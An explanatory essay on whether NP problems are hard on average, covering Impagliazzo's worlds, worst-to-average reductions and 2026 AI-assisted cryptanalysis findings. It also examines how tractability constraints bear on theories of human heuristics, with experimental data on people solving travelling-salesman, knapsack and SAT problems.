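Suppose f is a one-way function. A program picks a random x, computes y = f(x) and asks for any input that gives y. Anyone can check an answer by computing f, so this is an NP search problem, and the program has just sampled an instance of it. In Heuristica, some algorithm solves almost all such instances. This contradicts the assumption that f is one-way, so Heuristica has no one-way functions and none of the ciphers and signatures that depend on them. (Heuristica is defined by yes-or-no problems, but Ben-David and colleagues proved that if these are easy on average, finding solutions is too.)

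If even one such code is secure, we don't live in Heuristica. But a secure code requires much more than Heuristica being false. Heuristica is false if a single NP problem, under a single samplable distribution, is hard on a small but noticeable share of instances, whereas a cipher that an attacker could break for 1% of keys would be useless.

Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The case against Heuristica therefore rests on decades of failed attempts to break codes.

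### Optiland

*Fifty Years of P vs. NP* argues that better solvers and machine learning are bringing many of the benefits people expected from P = NP while codes remain safe. Fortnow calls this combination Optiland. In 2024 he noted that we seem to live in Heuristica and Cryptomania at once, which is impossible by definition. He concluded that Heuristica, despite its name, does not describe our ability to solve real-world problems. The 1995 definition does not cover a world in which people solve many NP problems in practice but cannot solve them all on average. Fortnow suggested adding a new world, perhaps called Practica, but did not know how to define it.

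Optiland and the case against Heuristica are compatible. Heuristica requires every NP problem to be easy under every samplable distribution, so one secure cipher is enough to refute it. Optiland requires only that solvers do well on the problems people actually give them. They would conflict only if Optiland required solvers to handle any instances that anyone could generate, since these would include the problem of breaking ciphers.

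Optiland's weakness is that nobody has specified which instances it covers. SAT solver researchers suggested to Fortnow that the hard problems are the ones designed to be hard. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP* similarly argues that codes survive because cryptographers choose instances for their difficulty, while applications and nature seldom supply the hardest ones. This is probably the usual pattern, but it doesn't seem to hold everywhere. Zhang and colleagues tested families of hardware-checking problems from ordinary engineering, and the solving time for some of them appeared to grow exponentially.

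The existence of secure ciphers is equally weak evidence about whether brains can manage with fast algorithms. A brain needs to handle only the instances it meets, and people rarely have to break ciphers mentally.

### From worst-case to average-case hardness

If P ≠ NP, any fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some instances. Ruling out Heuristica on this assumption alone would require proving that the assumption implies some NP problem is also hard on average.

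Such proofs exist for certain problems outside the NP-complete class. In the discrete logarithm problem, for a fixed prime p and number g, the task is to find x from the remainder when gˣ is divided by p. Multiplying that remainder by gʳ for a random r gives a random instance with the answer x + r. An algorithm that solves just 1% of instances can therefore solve any instance in about 100 attempts on average, using a new random r each time. So if the worst instances are hard, nearly all instances are. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists other problems with reductions from the worst case to the average case, including some about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

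Lattices matter because codes can be built on them. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that anyone who could solve certain random lattice problems could also estimate the shortest distance between points in any lattice. But Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that all known reductions like Ajtai's start from problems whose "no" answers also have short proofs, which theorists do not expect of NP-complete problems.

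There is a reason why the same approach is unlikely to work for SAT. Suppose a reduction could decide any formula by putting a fixed list of random questions to a program that solves some NP problem on average. Someone with unlimited computing power could then convince a sceptic that a formula has no solution:

1. The sceptic runs the reduction many times and sends all its questions to the prover.
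2. The prover answers them and backs up every "yes" with a solution.
3. The sceptic counts the "yes" answers and compares the total with the share that random questions should produce.

A dishonest prover can't fake a "yes", and too many false "no" answers would show up in the count. Every formula without a solution would therefore have a short proof that anyone could check with a little fixed advice for each input size, which most theorists think is impossible. Joan Feigenbaum and Fortnow made this argument in 1993 for questions whose distribution doesn't depend on the formula. Bogdanov and Trevisan later extended it to any reduction in which all the questions are chosen before any are answered. These results don't rule out reductions in which later questions depend on earlier answers, or reductions that use the solver's code.

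*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker result from 2007 by Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma. If some NP problems have no fast randomised algorithm, every fast algorithm has a samplable distribution on which it often errs. This would apply to a brain that ran polynomial-time algorithms. But a distribution on which one algorithm often errs may be easy for another, and a particular brain may never encounter the one that is hard for it.

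The largest advance since then concerns the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP to questions such as "Is there a smaller circuit that agrees with this one on every input?" Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then all of them have worst-case algorithms that take about 2^(n/log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. For n = 1,000 and a constant of 1, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but the bound still grows much faster than any polynomial.

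In October 2026 Goldberg and colleagues showed what reaching polynomial time would require. They studied the task of distinguishing strings that a short program can print within t steps from strings that even a slightly longer program can't print with more time. The programs may use an oracle that solves problems in the hierarchy in one step. The task has a fast algorithm exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, if "more time" means some power of t, or easy in the worst case, if it means t plus a polynomial in the length of the string.

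Closing the gap therefore means turning any fast algorithm for the first version into one for the second. Goldberg and colleagues also proved that "relativizing" arguments, which would still work if every program could consult the same outside source of answers, cannot close it. Ruling out Heuristica is at least as difficult, because doing so would also settle the question for the hierarchy.

### The cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026

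Until someone finds such a proof, the main evidence that NP problems can be hard on average is that attackers keep failing to break codes. In 2026, AI models began to succeed against some codes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks, neither of which affected a system in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other works on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for people who share a key.

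On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found flaws in part of the cryptography that secures the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start. They do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to resist quantum computers, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

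The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the attacks run in polynomial time or only make an exponential search somewhat faster. Only a polynomial-time attack would show that a problem is easy on average in Levin's sense. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green about the July findings, explains that anyone can test a complete break by running the code to see whether it recovers keys. Experts may be needed to check a modest speed-up, however, even when it comes with a formal proof.

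The findings do weaken the argument that a problem must be hard because experts have failed to solve it for decades. Impagliazzo warned in 1995 that there was no theoretical reason why factoring or discrete logarithms should be intractable, and he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". The number of experts was also small. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) infers that only a few thousand researchers are active in cryptography, based on the roughly 2,300 papers submitted to the field's main archive in 2025.

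Lattice codes also have the support of a reduction like Ajtai's, but a reduction only transfers hardness from the worst case to the average case. If the worst case turns out to be easy, the reduction no longer guarantees that the average case is hard. Anthropic has also recently published papers on lattice cryptography, but according to the joint statement, the December weaknesses are unrelated to them.

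Public-key codes rely on a few highly structured problems. If all of them turned out to be easy, we would live in Minicrypt, not Heuristica, and some NP problems would still be hard on average. Heuristica would require a way to reverse every candidate one-way function, including the many that scramble their input thoroughly. According to AI Frontiers, it is very unlikely that one trick would work on all of these. Breaking a public-key code by factoring, for example, would not give a fast method for SAT either, because nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete.

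Stronger attacks could eventually improve the evidence for average-case hardness. Willison (2026) quotes Green's hope that AI will give cryptographers "real confidence" in the problems that survive, unless none do or we live in Minicrypt.

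## Can heuristics tuned to goals and environments explain cognition?

People need fast methods only for the problems they encounter. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues propose that evolution and learning have supplied these methods as a collection of simple rules, each suited to a particular kind of task and setting. They call this collection the adaptive toolbox. A rule is "ecologically rational" if it works well in the setting where people use it.

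*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of catching a ball. A fielder could in principle calculate the ball's path from its speed, angle and spin. Instead, people run so that the angle of their gaze to the ball stays constant, which brings them to where it lands. Dogs catch Frisbees in a similar way.

### Take-the-best

Take-the-best, one of Gigerenzer's best-known heuristics, is a rule for choosing between two options. It compares them on one cue at a time, in order of validity, and chooses using the first cue on which they differ. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right answer when the options differ on it.

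Suppose someone has to guess which of two towns, Arden or Brook, has more people.

| Cue, most valid first | Arden | Brook |
|---|---|---|
| Has an airport | No | No |
| Has a university | Yes | No |
| Is on a main railway line | No | Yes |
| Has a cathedral | No | Yes |

Neither town has an airport, so the person moves on to universities. Only Arden has one, so the person picks Arden and ignores the remaining cues. Someone who counted the cues would pick Brook, which has two to Arden's one.

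The better rule depends on the environment. Suppose the four features add 8, 4, 2 and 1 units to a town's population. Arden scores 4 and Brook scores 3, so take-the-best is right to pick Arden. It is right for every pair of towns that differ on some feature, because each feature is worth more than all the later ones together. If the features were worth 4, 3, 2 and 2 units, Arden would score 3 and Brook 4, so take-the-best would be wrong.

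Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that using less information and less computation can improve accuracy. A rule that estimates a separate weight for every cue may fit chance patterns in the few cases a person has seen, and a simpler rule with fewer weights to estimate is less likely to do so. On this view, people would have reason to use heuristics even if they had unlimited time to think.

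### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, also start from limited resources, but they keep the idea that people do the best they can. The best heuristic is the one that maximises

expected value of the chosen action − cost of the thinking needed to choose it

The Rubik's cube illustrates the trade-off between finding the shortest solution and using a method people can learn. According to *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020), 20 moves are enough to solve the cube from any position, but the shortest solutions come from a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred standard sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side. These methods fit in a short booklet, so they are better for a person than the optimal solution.

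Gigerenzer and others object that finding the best trade-off is itself an optimisation problem, which each added constraint makes harder. In a passage quoted in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Lieder and Griffiths reply that they believe evolution has already found a good method for most decisions, so people never have to solve this problem directly. Both theories therefore rely on evolution or learning to match heuristics to tasks.

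### When the theory and the heuristic disagree

Many psychologists combine a general theory of what people compute with a heuristic for computing it. Paul Thagard, for example, proposed that people adopt the beliefs that fit together best. In his theory, a person should accept both or neither of two beliefs that support each other, and exactly one of two that conflict. The most coherent choice of beliefs satisfies as many of these constraints as possible. Finding it is NP-hard, but Thagard was reassured that fast approximate methods exist.

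In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij and colleagues argue that such a combination contradicts itself. By their definition, a heuristic for the function in the theory gives a different output from that function on at least some inputs, so it computes a different function. On those inputs, the theory and the heuristic predict different behavior.

Suppose someone has six beliefs in two groups of three. Within each group, every belief supports the other two. One belief in the first group also supports one in the second, which makes seven constraints in all. The person can satisfy every constraint only by accepting all six beliefs or rejecting all six.

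Now suppose the person starts by accepting the first group and rejecting the second, then changes one belief at a time whenever this satisfies more constraints. This starting point satisfies six constraints. Changing either of the two linked beliefs would satisfy the link but break two other constraints, and changing any other belief would break two, so the person changes nothing. Thagard's function predicts that the person will accept all six beliefs or none, while the heuristic predicts that they will accept only the first group, so evidence for one prediction would be evidence against the other.

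The contradiction arises only if the theorist offers f as a description of what people do. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a theory may also explain why a way of thinking is useful. A physicist can explain why the fielder's rule works without claiming that the fielder solves equations of motion. But a theorist who uses f this way is describing a standard of success, and still needs a separate account of the function the mind computes.

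### Five objections

Some modellers point out that their heuristic gave the right output on every input they tried. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that if f, the function a theory says people compute, is NP-hard, a fast heuristic must fail on other inputs, and there it still contradicts the theory. Their reply is logically correct but gives psychologists little reason to abandon a theory, since every scientific theory covers cases that haven't been tested. It matters more whether people ever encounter the inputs on which the heuristic fails.

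Van Rooij and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, any polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard function must fail on infinitely many inputs. If it failed on only finitely many, a program could store the right answers for those inputs in a table and use the heuristic for everything else. The program would then compute the NP-hard function in polynomial time, which would contradict P ≠ NP.

But infinitely many failures can be extremely rare. A program that always answers "no" when asked whether a graph can be coloured with three colours is wrong about infinitely many graphs. Yet if coin tosses decide which pairs of 100 nodes are joined, the chance that it is wrong is less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰. The proof therefore does not rule out a heuristic that fails so rarely that nobody would ever see it happen.

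The most serious objection is that a heuristic H may be right on every input that matters to people, and that the theory was only ever about those inputs. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that this changes the theory. People would then be computing f′, which matches the original function f but is defined only on the relevant inputs. H computes f′ exactly, so f′ is tractable.

On this reply, the main psychological point is correct, but the theorist must specify the relevant inputs and justify the choice. This is reasonable, because the theorist could otherwise count as relevant only the inputs on which the heuristic works.

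Another defence is that the heuristic's output is always close to the right one. If "close" means that it differs on at most a fixed number of beliefs, no fast algorithm can guarantee this for Thagard's theory. Suppose a fast algorithm decided which of 100 beliefs to accept and always differed from the best choice on at most three. Only 166,751 choices, including the output itself, are that close to the output, so a program could check them all and keep the most coherent, which would find the exact optimum in polynomial time. The same argument works for any fixed distance and for many other NP-hard functions.

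An output can also be close in value, meaning that it satisfies nearly as many constraints as the best one. This is achievable, for example, when every constraint is a conflict, because Thagard's problem is then the same as Max-Cut, for which the Goemans–Williamson method guarantees at least 87.8% of the optimum on average. But closeness in value doesn't help much in predicting what someone will believe. The split in the example satisfies six of the seven constraints, yet it differs from either perfect choice on half of the beliefs.

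Even if several fast heuristics together cover every input of an NP-hard problem, choosing the right one for each input is as hard as solving the problem. For SAT, one heuristic could always answer "yes" and another always "no". For every formula one of them is right, but choosing it means solving SAT. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that choosing is this hard for any fixed set of fast heuristics that always includes one with the right answer. If a fast procedure could pick out that answer, running all the heuristics and then the procedure would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

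This proof counts against a toolbox meant to handle every case of an NP-hard task. Gigerenzer does not need such a toolbox, because he expects each heuristic to work only in certain environments. Here too, restricting the inputs makes the theory workable.

### Revising the theory

Van Rooij and colleagues recommend changing the theory until its function is tractable. One option is to replace f with f_H, the function the heuristic computes, and test whether f_H describes people. Another is to restrict the inputs. A third, popular option is to accept imperfect solutions, but this may not help, as these variations on SAT show.

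| What the task asks for | Is it tractable? |
|---|---|
| Whether a formula has a solution, with the right answer at least 51% of the time | No |
| An assignment that satisfies as many clauses as the person chooses to aim for | No |
| A perfect yes-or-no answer when each clause has at most two variables | Yes |
| The largest possible number of satisfied clauses, with at most two variables each | No |
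| A chosen number of satisfied clauses, with at most two variables each | Yes, if the number is small |

These answers assume that P ≠ NP and, for the 51% version, that randomness does not make polynomial-time algorithms more powerful. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the 51% version as being right with probability above one half, but the margin above one half must be fixed. A program can beat a coin toss by testing one random assignment and, if it fails, guessing with a slight bias towards "no". For a formula with 100 variables, its advantage may be less than one in 2¹⁰⁰.

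Satisfying every clause of a logical formula is easy when each clause has two variables, because setting one variable forces the values of others in a chain, with no further guessing. For clauses of any length, even satisfying "enough" of them is hard in general, because "enough" may mean all of them. Psychologists who replace ideal rationality with a more modest standard therefore still need to prove that the new task is tractable.

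Van Rooij adds that an intractable theory may describe people correctly on every input they can handle, but also cover inputs they can't. In that case, hardness proofs can help show how general a mental capacity could be.

Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who favour Bayesian theories of the mind, think such revisions are unnecessary. They argue that people behave only *as if* they calculated the best response, just as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics. Evolution or long learning may have built in the behaviour.

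In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) reply that evolution is very unlikely to have stored the answers in advance for most mental capacities, because people can understand new sentences and sort new objects without any obvious limit. If the brain computes answers as needed, the function must be tractable, whether or not the process is conscious. They also point out that a theory of flight covering arbitrary storms would credit birds with an ability they don't have, since birds can't fly in every wind. Similarly, people may behave as if they computed f because they compute a restricted version of it that gives the same answers in normal conditions.

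### Approximate Bayesian reasoning

Supporters of Bayesian theories often say that the brain approximates calculations that would be too hard to do exactly. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), tested this claim on the task of finding the most probable explanation, which is the most likely combination of values, given some evidence, for all the unobserved variables in a Bayesian network.

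They cite Shimony's proof that this task is NP-hard, and another proof that even finding an explanation with close to the highest probability is NP-hard. Finding one with a probability of at least q is also NP-hard, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

A rough answer can be as hard to find as an exact one, as the network that encodes a SAT formula in coin flips shows. If the evidence is that the formula is true, an explanation has a probability above zero only if its coin flips satisfy the formula. Finding any explanation with a probability above zero, however small, would therefore solve SAT.

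Modellers nevertheless find that their approximation algorithms often run fast and perform well. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that this happens when the inputs are restricted in a way that makes the task tractable. It is enough, for example, that the network has small treewidth, meaning that its variables connect almost like a chain or a tree.

Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each depends directly only on the one before. A program can find the exact best explanation by moving along the chain and storing two candidates at each step, the best one ending in "yes" and the best one ending in "no". Extending them takes four calculations per variable, or about 4,000 in total, although there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible explanations.

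Different tasks need different restrictions. Dagum and Luby's condition that no conditional probability be too extreme makes it easy to estimate probabilities in a network. Small treewidth does not make it easy to find the most probable values of only some unobserved variables while averaging over the rest. James Park and Adnan Darwiche showed in 2004 that this task is NP-hard even on networks without loops.

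Kwisthout (2015) noted that it was still unclear whether approximating this last version could be tractable under conditions that leave the exact version hard. If not, any restriction that made approximation tractable would also make the exact version tractable, and approximation would add nothing. To defend a Bayesian theory of some capacity, psychologists therefore need evidence about the structure of the problems people face, as well as an approximation algorithm.

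### Where would the toolbox come from?

A heuristic that is easy to use may still be hard to find. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* that the toolbox theory merely moves the intractable computation from thinking to adaptation.

Rich and colleagues define the problem as follows. An environment is a list of situations. In each one, certain events are present and certain actions are satisfactory. A heuristic is a "fast-and-frugal tree", a list of cues that a creature checks in order until one of them triggers an action. Such trees can represent eight of the ten heuristics on a list that Gigerenzer and colleagues have proposed. A toolbox contains one or more trees and a further tree that selects among them. Its ecological rationality is

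number of situations in which it selects a satisfactory action ÷ total number of situations

Adaptation has to find a toolbox of limited size that reaches a required score. The mathematics is the same whether this happens through evolution, learning or culture. With ten possible actions, there are about 56 million toolboxes for an environment with five events and about 3 × 10¹⁹⁸ for one with 100 events.

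Otworowska and colleagues proved NP-hardness by a reduction from dominating set, since a large number of possibilities does not by itself make a search hard. Dominating set is the problem of finding k nodes in a graph such that every other node is joined to at least one of them. In a simplified version of the reduction, an animal must flee from many dangers and otherwise stay put. Each danger shows several warning signs, and the animal can check at most k signs, so it needs k signs such that every danger shows at least one of them. To translate a graph into this task, each node is given its own danger and its own sign, and each danger shows the signs of its node and that node's neighbours. The animal can then always react correctly exactly when the graph has a dominating set of size k.

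Rich and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-hard for any fixed score above zero. It remains hard even when an adequate toolbox is guaranteed to exist, so adaptation may not be able to find heuristics that work well in an environment where they exist.

They also found that adjusting an existing toolbox is NP-hard, like building one, even when the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time. If a fast method could always make the adjustment, someone could start with a tiny environment, add one element at a time and readjust after each step. This would produce a toolbox for any environment in polynomial time.

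*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* extends the hardness result to resource-rational minds and to minds built entirely from specialised modules. By contrast, a mind that always maximises expected utility is easy to evolve, because one short program can try every action and pick the best, but that program is intractable to run.

The proofs require a method that works in every possible environment and keeps the toolbox within a strict size limit. Relaxing the limit can make the problem much easier. In the warning-sign example, an animal could repeatedly add the sign that covers the most dangers not yet covered. For 1,000 dangers, this quick method needs at most about 7.5 times the minimum number of signs.

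Low scores can also be easy to reach in simple environments. If there are two possible actions and exactly one is right in each situation, always taking the action that is right more often succeeds at least half the time. Low scores can therefore be hard to reach only in environments with many actions, or with situations in which no action works.

### Evolutionary time and friendly environments

Even billions of years of evolution don't help much with an exponential search. If 10⁴⁰ creatures had each tried a different toolbox for an environment with 100 events, they would have tried fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁸ of the possibilities. Natural selection is more efficient than blind trial because it builds on partial successes. But random mutation and selection are a form of randomised computation, and theorists do not expect randomised algorithms to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

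A better reply is that evolution only had to find toolboxes for the environments that existed, and it may have done so by luck. Rich and colleagues compare this to seeing a coin land tails 100 times in a row and explaining it as luck with a fair coin. An adaptationist explanation should show why the result was likely. Because environments keep changing, evolution would also have to get lucky repeatedly.

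This demand is fair, but Rich and colleagues go too far when they conclude that we should not expect evolution to yield adaptive toolboxes. A worst-case proof shows that no fast process succeeds in every case. It doesn't show how likely such a process was to succeed in the environments our ancestors lived in, which may have been easy cases.

Rich and colleagues accept that the hard cases may never arise in practice, and they want researchers to identify the conditions that exclude them. These conditions must ensure that good heuristics can be found as well as that they work. For example, betting on the more famous tennis player is a good rule if famous players usually win, but this doesn't explain how anyone would discover the rule. Discovery would be easier if each useful cue improved decisions a little by itself, because selection or learning could then add cues one at a time.

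The 2020 paper on evolution speculates that evolution did only part of the tuning, and may have produced minds that can flexibly configure their own strategies in a world that is "friendly" to both thinking and evolution. The paper acknowledges that this is a direction for research and not yet an explanation.

### When the two answers become the same claim

Suppose the brain runs a search that takes exponential time in the worst case but finishes quickly on every input a creature meets. If a single polynomial bounds the search's running time on all those inputs, the function it computes is tractable on them, and the search is a polynomial-time algorithm for that restricted function. We can then describe the brain either as running an exponential algorithm that its environment keeps fast or as running a polynomial-time algorithm on a narrower problem. Any finite set of inputs has such a bound,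 so calling the restricted function tractable is informative only if the bound is low enough for a brain.

The two descriptions are not equivalent if the search is only usually fast, because occasional very long runs would break the polynomial limit. The theorist would then need a claim about averages instead. The descriptions also differ if the brain uses a heuristic that sometimes gives a different answer from f on inputs people meet, since that heuristic computes a different function, not a restricted version of f.

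The descriptions can agree about ordinary inputs but suggest different behaviour on unusual ones. A complete search would slow down but eventually find the right answer, while a method that relies on the usual restrictions might answer at its normal speed and be wrong. Experimenters can look for this difference by giving people unusual problems and measuring their speed and errors.

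## How well do people solve NP-hard problems?

Psychologists have tested people on several NP-hard problems, mostly using small instances made from random dots or numbers. They use the travelling salesman problem most often, because anyone can understand it and a computer can find the shortest tour for comparison. They have also used SAT and the knapsack problem, in which people choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. People usually find a nearly optimal tour or knapsack within a few minutes, but they often miss the optimal one.

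### Short tours

In 1996 James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod asked 45 people to draw the shortest tour through sets of 10 dots, and 20 people to do the same with 20 dots. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) reports that people's tours were on average 3.8% longer than the shortest one for 10 dots and 6.3% longer for 20. Always going to the nearest unvisited dot gave tours that averaged 6.0% and 11.5% longer than the shortest.

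Two later studies timed people as they worked on a computer. *A Model of Fast Human Performance on a Computationally Hard Problem* (Best, 2005) used up to 30 dots and did not let people undo a move. *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (Dry, Lee and colleagues) gave each of 40 people 12 maps of different sizes, from 10 to 120 dots, with no time limit.

| Study | Dots | Average extra length | Average time |
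|---|---|---|---|
| MacGregor and Ormerod | 10 | 3.8% | Up to 5 minutes allowed |
| MacGregor and Ormerod | 20 | 6.3% | Up to 5 minutes allowed |
| Best | 10 | 1.7% | 15 seconds |
| Best | 20 | 4.1% | 29 seconds |
| Best | 30 | 5.0% | 52 seconds |
| Dry and colleagues | 70 to 120 | About 11% | About 2 to 3.5 minutes |

A tour 11% longer than the shortest is good for a person, but a computer can easily beat it. On large random maps, a simple local search that repeatedly swaps two roads in the tour for two others gets within about 5% of the shortest tour. People's short tours are therefore no evidence that they can solve the NP-hard problem, which is to find the shortest tour.

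### How time grows with the number of dots

In the study by Dry and colleagues, the time people took to draw a tour grew by about 1.7 seconds per dot, from roughly 23 seconds for 10 dots to three and a half minutes for 120. Some of that time was spent moving the mouse. Five people traced finished tours, and subtracting their times left about 1.1 seconds per dot for deciding where to go.

A straight line fitted the times about as well as a curve proportional to n ln n, which is only slightly steeper. A curve proportional to n² was about a billion times less likely than the straight line for total time, and about 2,400 times less likely than the n ln n curve for decision time. A second experiment with 70 people found the same pattern.

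These times rule out a search through any large share of the possible tours, but they don't show that the brain runs a linear-time algorithm. The visual system probably does part of the work in parallel, which could make a quadratic method look linear. People also chose when to stop, and their tours got worse as the maps grew to about 70 dots, so the times measure how long people were willing to work rather than how long the problem takes to solve. Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, found that people improved with repeated tries and feedback, although after many tries they became worse at telling good connections from bad ones.

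The times are also evidence that people don't use an exact search whose running time is exponential only in the number of inner dots, meaning those inside a rubber band stretched around the map. A typical random map of 120 dots has only 12 or 13 on the rubber band, so a method whose running time doubles with each inner dot would need about 2¹⁰⁷ steps, or 10³². People must be doing something else, even though MacGregor and Ormerod found that difficulty for people depended on the number of inner dots and not on the total.

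### Outlines and clusters

MacGregor and colleagues proposed that people start from the outline of the map. In their model, a person imagines the rubber band, picks a starting dot and travels round in one direction. At each stretch of the band, the person considers the closest inner dot and detours through it, unless it is closer to another stretch, in which case the person leaves it for later.

In the 1996 experiments, 449 of 455 tours visited the outer dots in order around the boundary, and only 11 tours crossed themselves. A tour that never crosses itself always visits the outer dots in order, so people may have produced this order simply by avoiding crossings. The lengths of the model's best tours differed from those of the best human tours by an average of 0% to 3.5%, depending on the number of dots. But any method that finds good tours would do about as well on this comparison, because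 all nearly shortest tours have similar lengths.

Graham, Joshi and Pizlo proposed a "pyramid" model in 2000. It starts with a blurred version of the map, in which nearby dots merge into clusters, and plans a tour of the clusters. It then sharpens the map step by step and fills in the details of the tour. Hélie and Pizlo, in *When is psychology research useful in artificial intelligence*, give an example with 13 dots in four clusters. There are over 200 million possible tours of the dots, but only three possible tours of the four clusters. Visiting the dots within a cluster in the wrong order adds little to the tour's length.

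In *Use of clustering in human solutions of the traveling salesperson problem*, 67 people divided 40 sets of dots into clusters and then drew a tour of each set. For 52% of the sets, the tour followed the person's own clusters perfectly. UC Irvine's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025) cites this figure as evidence for a divide-and-conquer strategy. The figure gives that strategy some support, but any short tour tends to finish one group of dots before moving to the next, and marking the clusters first may have encouraged people to follow them.

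Mouse movements give more direct evidence about the procedure people use. Best found that people moved the mouse around the map before making their first connections, but later moved it only among nearby dots. Under the outline model, people would keep considering distant dots, while the pyramid model has no stage at which a person works from one dot to the next. Blurring everything except the area around the pointer did not make people's tours worse, so a rough view of the rest of the map seems to be enough.

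Best's own model first plans a rough tour of the clusters. It then looks for the shortest path through the next few dots, at most six at a time, makes one move and plans again. The last of the six is fixed as the target, so the model has at most 120 orders to try per move. For a map of 120 dots, that is at most 14,400 orders in total, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁹⁶ possible tours.

Both explanations of how people think quickly fit this model. It searches exhaustively within each small group, but the groups don't get larger as dots are added, so the number of orders it tries grows only linearly with the number of dots.

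### When the eye cannot help

The same kind of problem becomes harder for people when they cannot see it as a map. Ormerod and Chronicle (1999), in *Global perceptual processing in problem solving*, cite a 1974 study by Polivanova in which people found better tours of 4 to 10 points when shown dots than when given a table of distances. In the 1999 paper's first experiment, 24 students rated how good various tours looked as shapes, and the ratings fell steadily as the tours got longer. People may therefore prefer short tours partly because their shapes look good.

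Hélie and Pizlo also report that people struggle with "non-metric" problems, in which, unlike on a map, a detour can be shorter than the direct road. Dots that look close together may therefore not belong next to each other in the solution. In *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026) attribute good performance on ordinary maps mainly to perception and say it is unclear how much planning ahead contributes.

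People are also much worse at finding long tours than short ones. *Optimizing and “Pessimizing”* (Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod, 2006) found that people did worse at this task than a simple algorithm that always goes to the furthest unvisited dot. Complexity theory gives no reason to expect the difference. If distances follow a street grid, finding the longest tour takes polynomial time, while finding the shortest is NP-hard. This supports the idea that people have a method suited to short routes on flat maps rather than a general ability to solve such problems.

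### Packing a knapsack

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items each. Participants had two attempts of up to four minutes at each problem and earned more for more valuable sets. They found the best set in only 37% of attempts, ranging from 3% on the hardest problem to 74% on the easiest. But their sets were worth 97.4% of the best value on average, compared with 85.3% for knapsacks filled at random.

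People tended to begin greedily, by adding the items with the most value per unit of weight. They then swapped items to improve the result. They tried an average of 14 different sets per attempt, although there were an average of 1,381 ways to fill the knapsack. They rarely removed incorrect items added early on, so early mistakes tended to persist.

Sahni-k is the number of items a person must choose by trial before the greedy rule finds the best solution. Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kg and has a 6 kg tent worth 13 points and two 5 kg bags worth 10 points each. The greedy rule packs the tent first, and then neither bag fits. If the hiker starts with one bag, the greedy rule adds the other for the best possible total of 20 points, so Sahni-k is 1.

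Success fell as Sahni-k rose, as it had in an earlier study of 124 people on the same eight problems. With 12 items, there are 12 ways to choose one item to pack first, 66 ways to choose two and 220 ways to choose three. Fourteen tries would roughly cover the single items, so people could have searched systematically and stopped early. But someone who packed greedily and then made a few unsystematic swaps would also fail more often as Sahni-k rose.

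People often did not know when they had found the best set. Of those who found it on their first attempt at a problem, 31% failed to find it on their second. A set's value was also only weakly correlated with the number of changes needed to reach the best set (−0.22 on average), so a high-value set was not necessarily nearly right. As with the beliefs in Thagard's theory, closeness in value is a poor guide to what someone will choose.

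### Measuring the hardness of a single problem

Sahni-k measures difficulty for one kind of algorithm, and people may use another. In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) looked for measures that do not assume a particular algorithm. They gave 24 people SAT formulas and 23 people travelling salesman problems, and compared the results with those of an earlier knapsack experiment. All the problems were yes-or-no questions, such as whether any tour stays within a given length.

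Half of the problems were close to the phase transition, where random problems change from mostly having a solution to mostly having none. The other half were well away from it on either side. The odds of a correct answer were about one-eighth as high near the transition as away from it for tours, one-fifth as high for SAT and one-quarter as high for knapsacks. The percentages in the last two columns of the table are rough estimates based on these ratios and overall accuracy.

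| Problem | Size | Time limit | Overall accuracy | Away from the transition | Near the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% | 96% | 74% |
| SAT | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% | 95% | 79% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% | 92% | 74% |

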